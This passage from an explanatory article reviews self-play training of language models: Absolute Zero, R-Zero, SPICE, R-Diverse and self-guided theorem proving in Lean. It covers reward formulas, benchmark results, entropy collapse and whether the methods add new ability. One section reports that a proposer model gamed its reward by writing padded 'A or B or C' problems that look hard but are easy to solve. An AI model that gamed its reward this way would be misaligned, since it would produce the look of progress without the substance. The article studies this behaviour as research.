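4. Python checks the answers. The proposer gets a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded, the solver gets a reward for correct answers, and both rewards train the same network.

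The solver may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program from examples and a short description. Suppose a program reverses a list and then removes the first item. The input [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 1], but so does [1, 2, 7]. When the solver has to find the input, Python therefore runs the program on the solver's answer and accepts any input that gives the required output.

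For the second task, the proposer also writes a program and an input, but for the third it starts from an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input, though the model had already been pretrained on a great deal of human code.

Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen coding model with seven billion parameters on coding tasks alone. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests. Other models trained on programming problems chosen by people gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. The model's overall score of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of the same size, which had learned from 57,000 problems chosen by people.

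The gains depended on the starting model. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on problems chosen by people.

### A majority vote instead of an answer key

Python can check a program but not an ordinary mathematics question. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the solver's own majority answer as the answer key. They start with two copies of a base model and train them in turn:

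1. The solver stays fixed while the proposer learns to write questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one.
3. The proposer stays fixed while the solver trains on these questions, with a reward for giving the most common answer.
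4. The cycle starts again with the improved solver.

If s is the solver's success rate, the two systems reward the proposer as follows:

Absolute Zero: 1 − s, but 0 if s is 0 or 1

R-Zero: 1 − 2|s − ½|

R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for questions that share much of their wording with others in the same batch. Without that penalty, the rewards for a problem that the solver attempts eight times are:

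| Times solved | Success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 (cannot occur) |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neither Absolute Zero nor R-Zero rewards problems that are always solved. With eight attempts per problem, Absolute Zero gives its highest reward, 0.875, to a problem solved once, while R-Zero gives its highest reward to a problem solved half the time, when results vary most.

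Absolute Zero counts a problem as solved when Python accepts the solver's answer, while R-Zero counts it as solved when the answer matches the solver's most common one. The first R-Zero entry can't occur because the most common answer must appear at least once. If all eight answers differ, s is one eighth and the proposer still gets a reward of 0.25. If the solver gives the same wrong answer eight times, R-Zero counts the problem as solved every time.

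R-Zero nevertheless raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.1. Questions from an untrained proposer raised it only to 45.0, so the proposer's training helped. Removing the filter in step 2 lowered the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2 to 26.7, partly because the filter also removes badly written questions.

The majority answers used as the answer key became less accurate as the questions got harder. VentureBeat reports that their accuracy, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first cycle to 63% in the third. Chengsong Huang, the study's first author, acknowledged to the outlet that this is a fundamental problem for the approach.

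### Taking problems from documents

Liu, Jin and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory attribute such trouble to two causes. A model that trains on its own unchecked answers can reinforce its mistakes, and a proposer with the same knowledge as the solver has difficulty writing questions that are new to it. In *SPICE* (2025), the proposer therefore reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question and answer based on it. The solver must answer without seeing the document.

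One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Later it invented a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asked how far away the star was. The solver had to work out that

moon's diameter / moon's distance = star's diameter / star's distance

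The invented moon is as wide as ours and 374,000 kilometres away. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 150 million kilometres away. The proposer made this new problem from facts in the document.

Like R-Zero, SPICE rewards the proposer most when the solver succeeds half the time, but its reward falls more slowly near that point. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns the proposer about 0.82 in SPICE and 0.50 in R-Zero. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on 11 tests. The SPICE researchers ran all the methods.

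| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.8% |
| R-Zero | 39.5% |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7% |
| Fixed proposer eight times as large | 43.0% |
| SPICE | 44.9% |

In a separate comparison of training runs, SPICE reached 43.9% with documents and 40.7% without them. The model still improved when it had only its own knowledge.

The researchers also tested the two roles against saved versions of each other, much as Cliff and Miller had done with pursuers and evaders. The solver saved at step 200 answered 55% of the questions from the step-200 proposer but only 35% of those from the final proposer. The final solver answered 85% of the step-200 proposer's questions. Both roles had changed in the expected direction, and the solver had kept its earlier skill. However, the step-200 solver's lower score on the final proposer's questions could also mean that more of those questions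 were faulty, since a proposer can still misread the documents it is given.

Other projects have extended the proposer-solver setup to new areas. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that turns the proposer's ideas into pictures for the solver to interpret. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to search for information, and *LongZero* (2026) applies the idea to reasoning over long texts.

### How progress stops

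Most of R-Zero's improvement came in the first cycle. The average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 48.1 after one cycle, 48.4 after two and 49.1 after three, then fell to 46.5 after four. Smaller models peaked earlier. In a later reproduction, the score after five cycles was 42.9, almost the same as at the start.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that reproduction in *R-Diverse* and blame repetition that R-Zero's penalty doesn't detect. The penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier cycles, much as Nolfi and Floreano's robots returned to earlier strategies. GPT-4o judged 71% of one cycle's questions to be duplicates of earlier ones, and this share later rose to 84%.

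A question can also be new only in its wording. If a farmer's chickens and rabbits have 10 heads and 28 legs in total, there must be six chickens and four rabbits. If a car park holds 10 cars and motorcycles with 28 wheels in total, exactly the same calculation gives six motorcycles and four cars.

R-Diverse has another model translate each question into a short program, replacing details such as chickens or cars with neutral names, and then compares the programs. The proposer loses reward if a question is too similar to any one earlier question or to the earlier questions on average. About 30% of the solver's training questions come from previous cycles, so that it keeps practising old skills.

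With these changes, the mathematics score kept rising for five cycles and reached 52.6. Without the penalty for repeating old questions it reached 49.6, and without the comparison of programs it reached 50.5. The questions also became harder. The solver from the first cycle answered 55% of the questions from that cycle but 41% of those from the fifth. These results are good evidence that repetition contributed to R-Zero's decline, but five cycles are too few to show that progress would continue.

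Training for longer exposed another problem. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They gave it 3,323 target problems and ran about 200 rounds, with eight attempts at each problem per round. For every target still unsolved, a proposer wrote a related problem that was meant to be easier.

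When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it began writing long problems with artificial complications. More than 80% of them eventually required proving that at least one of several statements was true, compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A statement like "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so adding parts may be an easy way to make a problem look difficult while keeping it solvable. The solver got more problems it could learn from, but they helped it less with the target problems.

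Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a third role, called the guide. It scores each new problem for how closely it relates to its target and how clearly it is written, and the proposer's reward becomes

(1 − s) × guide's score

The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30%. With the guide, the new problems kept roughly the same length and form as the targets.

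The researchers fitted a curve to each run to estimate what share of the targets it would eventually solve. The estimate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. This difference is not much larger than the 1.1% by which the estimates varied when the researchers left out some of the data. Showing the proposer an unsolved target made a bigger difference. A proposer that saw no targets and had no guide was no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

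The guide needed a lot of human help. Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and revised the guide's instructions to address them. The guide stayed fixed, and they expect harder targets to require one that learns.

### When the answers become too similar

Progress can also stop because the solver gives nearly the same answer every time. Researchers use entropy to measure how varied a model's choices are. For a choice between two words, entropy is 0.69 if both are equally likely and about 0.06 if one has a 99% chance. When entropy is very low, a model's eight attempts at a problem tend to be all correct or all wrong, and Absolute Zero's proposer gets no reward in either case.

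In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the solver's entropy collapsed when it was trained with CISPO, a common type of training method that compares several answers to the same problem. Its success rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The final result was essentially the same as training without a proposer. Cartlidge and Bullock had tried to fix the same problem, which they called disengagement, in evolving parasites. Training the solver only on correct answers to problems it solved at most half the time kept its entropy stable.

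In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) measured the same decline in entropy under Absolute Zero, in models with three and seven billion parameters. Entropy fell further in the solver's role than in the proposer's. In the smaller model, it stayed higher when the proposer's role received no training.

Freezing the proposer isn't an attractive remedy, though. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the solver soon learned what it could from a fixed proposer's problems, and it did worse than when the proposer kept learning without a guide. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, also uses a fixed language model to write practice problems, according to Bailey and colleagues. A stronger fixed model may take longer to run out of useful problems.

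Changing the reward has given mixed results. In SPICE, Absolute Zero's reward led to an average score of 40.7%, R-Zero's to 43.6% and SPICE's own to 44.9%. But when Chae and colleagues gave Absolute Zero a reward that peaks at a success rate of one half, its final accuracy fell by 2%. The best difficulty may depend on how else the system selects problems.

### New ability, or better use of an old one?

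A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves reliably what it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two by allowing many attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while a trained model always solves half the problems and never the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% on average and the trained model 50%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves over 99% of the problems at least once, while the trained model still solves 50%. The trained model would be much more useful, but it solves no problem that the base model couldn't already solve with enough attempts.

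Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this with Absolute Zero. On two coding tests and a mathematics competition, the trained models outperformed the base models when given few attempts but did worse when given many. The difference at many attempts was not statistically significant, so training may not have reduced the range of problems the models could solve. But the results gave no evidence that the trained models could solve problems the base models couldn't.

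They also argue formally that self-play of this kind can't go further. Training strengthens answers the model has produced, so a correct answer with zero probability will never appear. This is true but matters little in practice, because a language model normally gives every possible answer some tiny probability. The researchers therefore add a version for very unlikely answers, in which each training step can multiply their total probability by at most a certain factor. But even with a factor of 1.1, 200 steps could multiply that probability by about 190 million. Practising one problem can also change how a model approaches another whose answer it has never found.

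The best evidence for added ability comes from theorem proving. Bailey and colleagues' self-play system solved almost 10% of the 1,346 target problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This comparison favours self-play, because the researchers chose problems that ordinary training had failed to solve and counted self-play's solutions over twice as many attempts. A second run of ordinary training would probably have solved a few as well. But self-play also did clearly better on the full set of targets, and it beat repeated attempts by the untrained model.

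The 7-billion-parameter model also solved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the smaller model had about 1,600 attempts at each problem during training, while the larger one had four.

Absolute Zero's models practised on problems they invented themselves and then took unrelated tests. The theorem prover practised on problems written to lead towards particular targets, and the researchers counted how many of those targets it reached. Its success is good evidence that self-play can let a model find a proof that was practically out of reach when someone supplies the goal, but weaker evidence that a model choosing its own problems would do the same.
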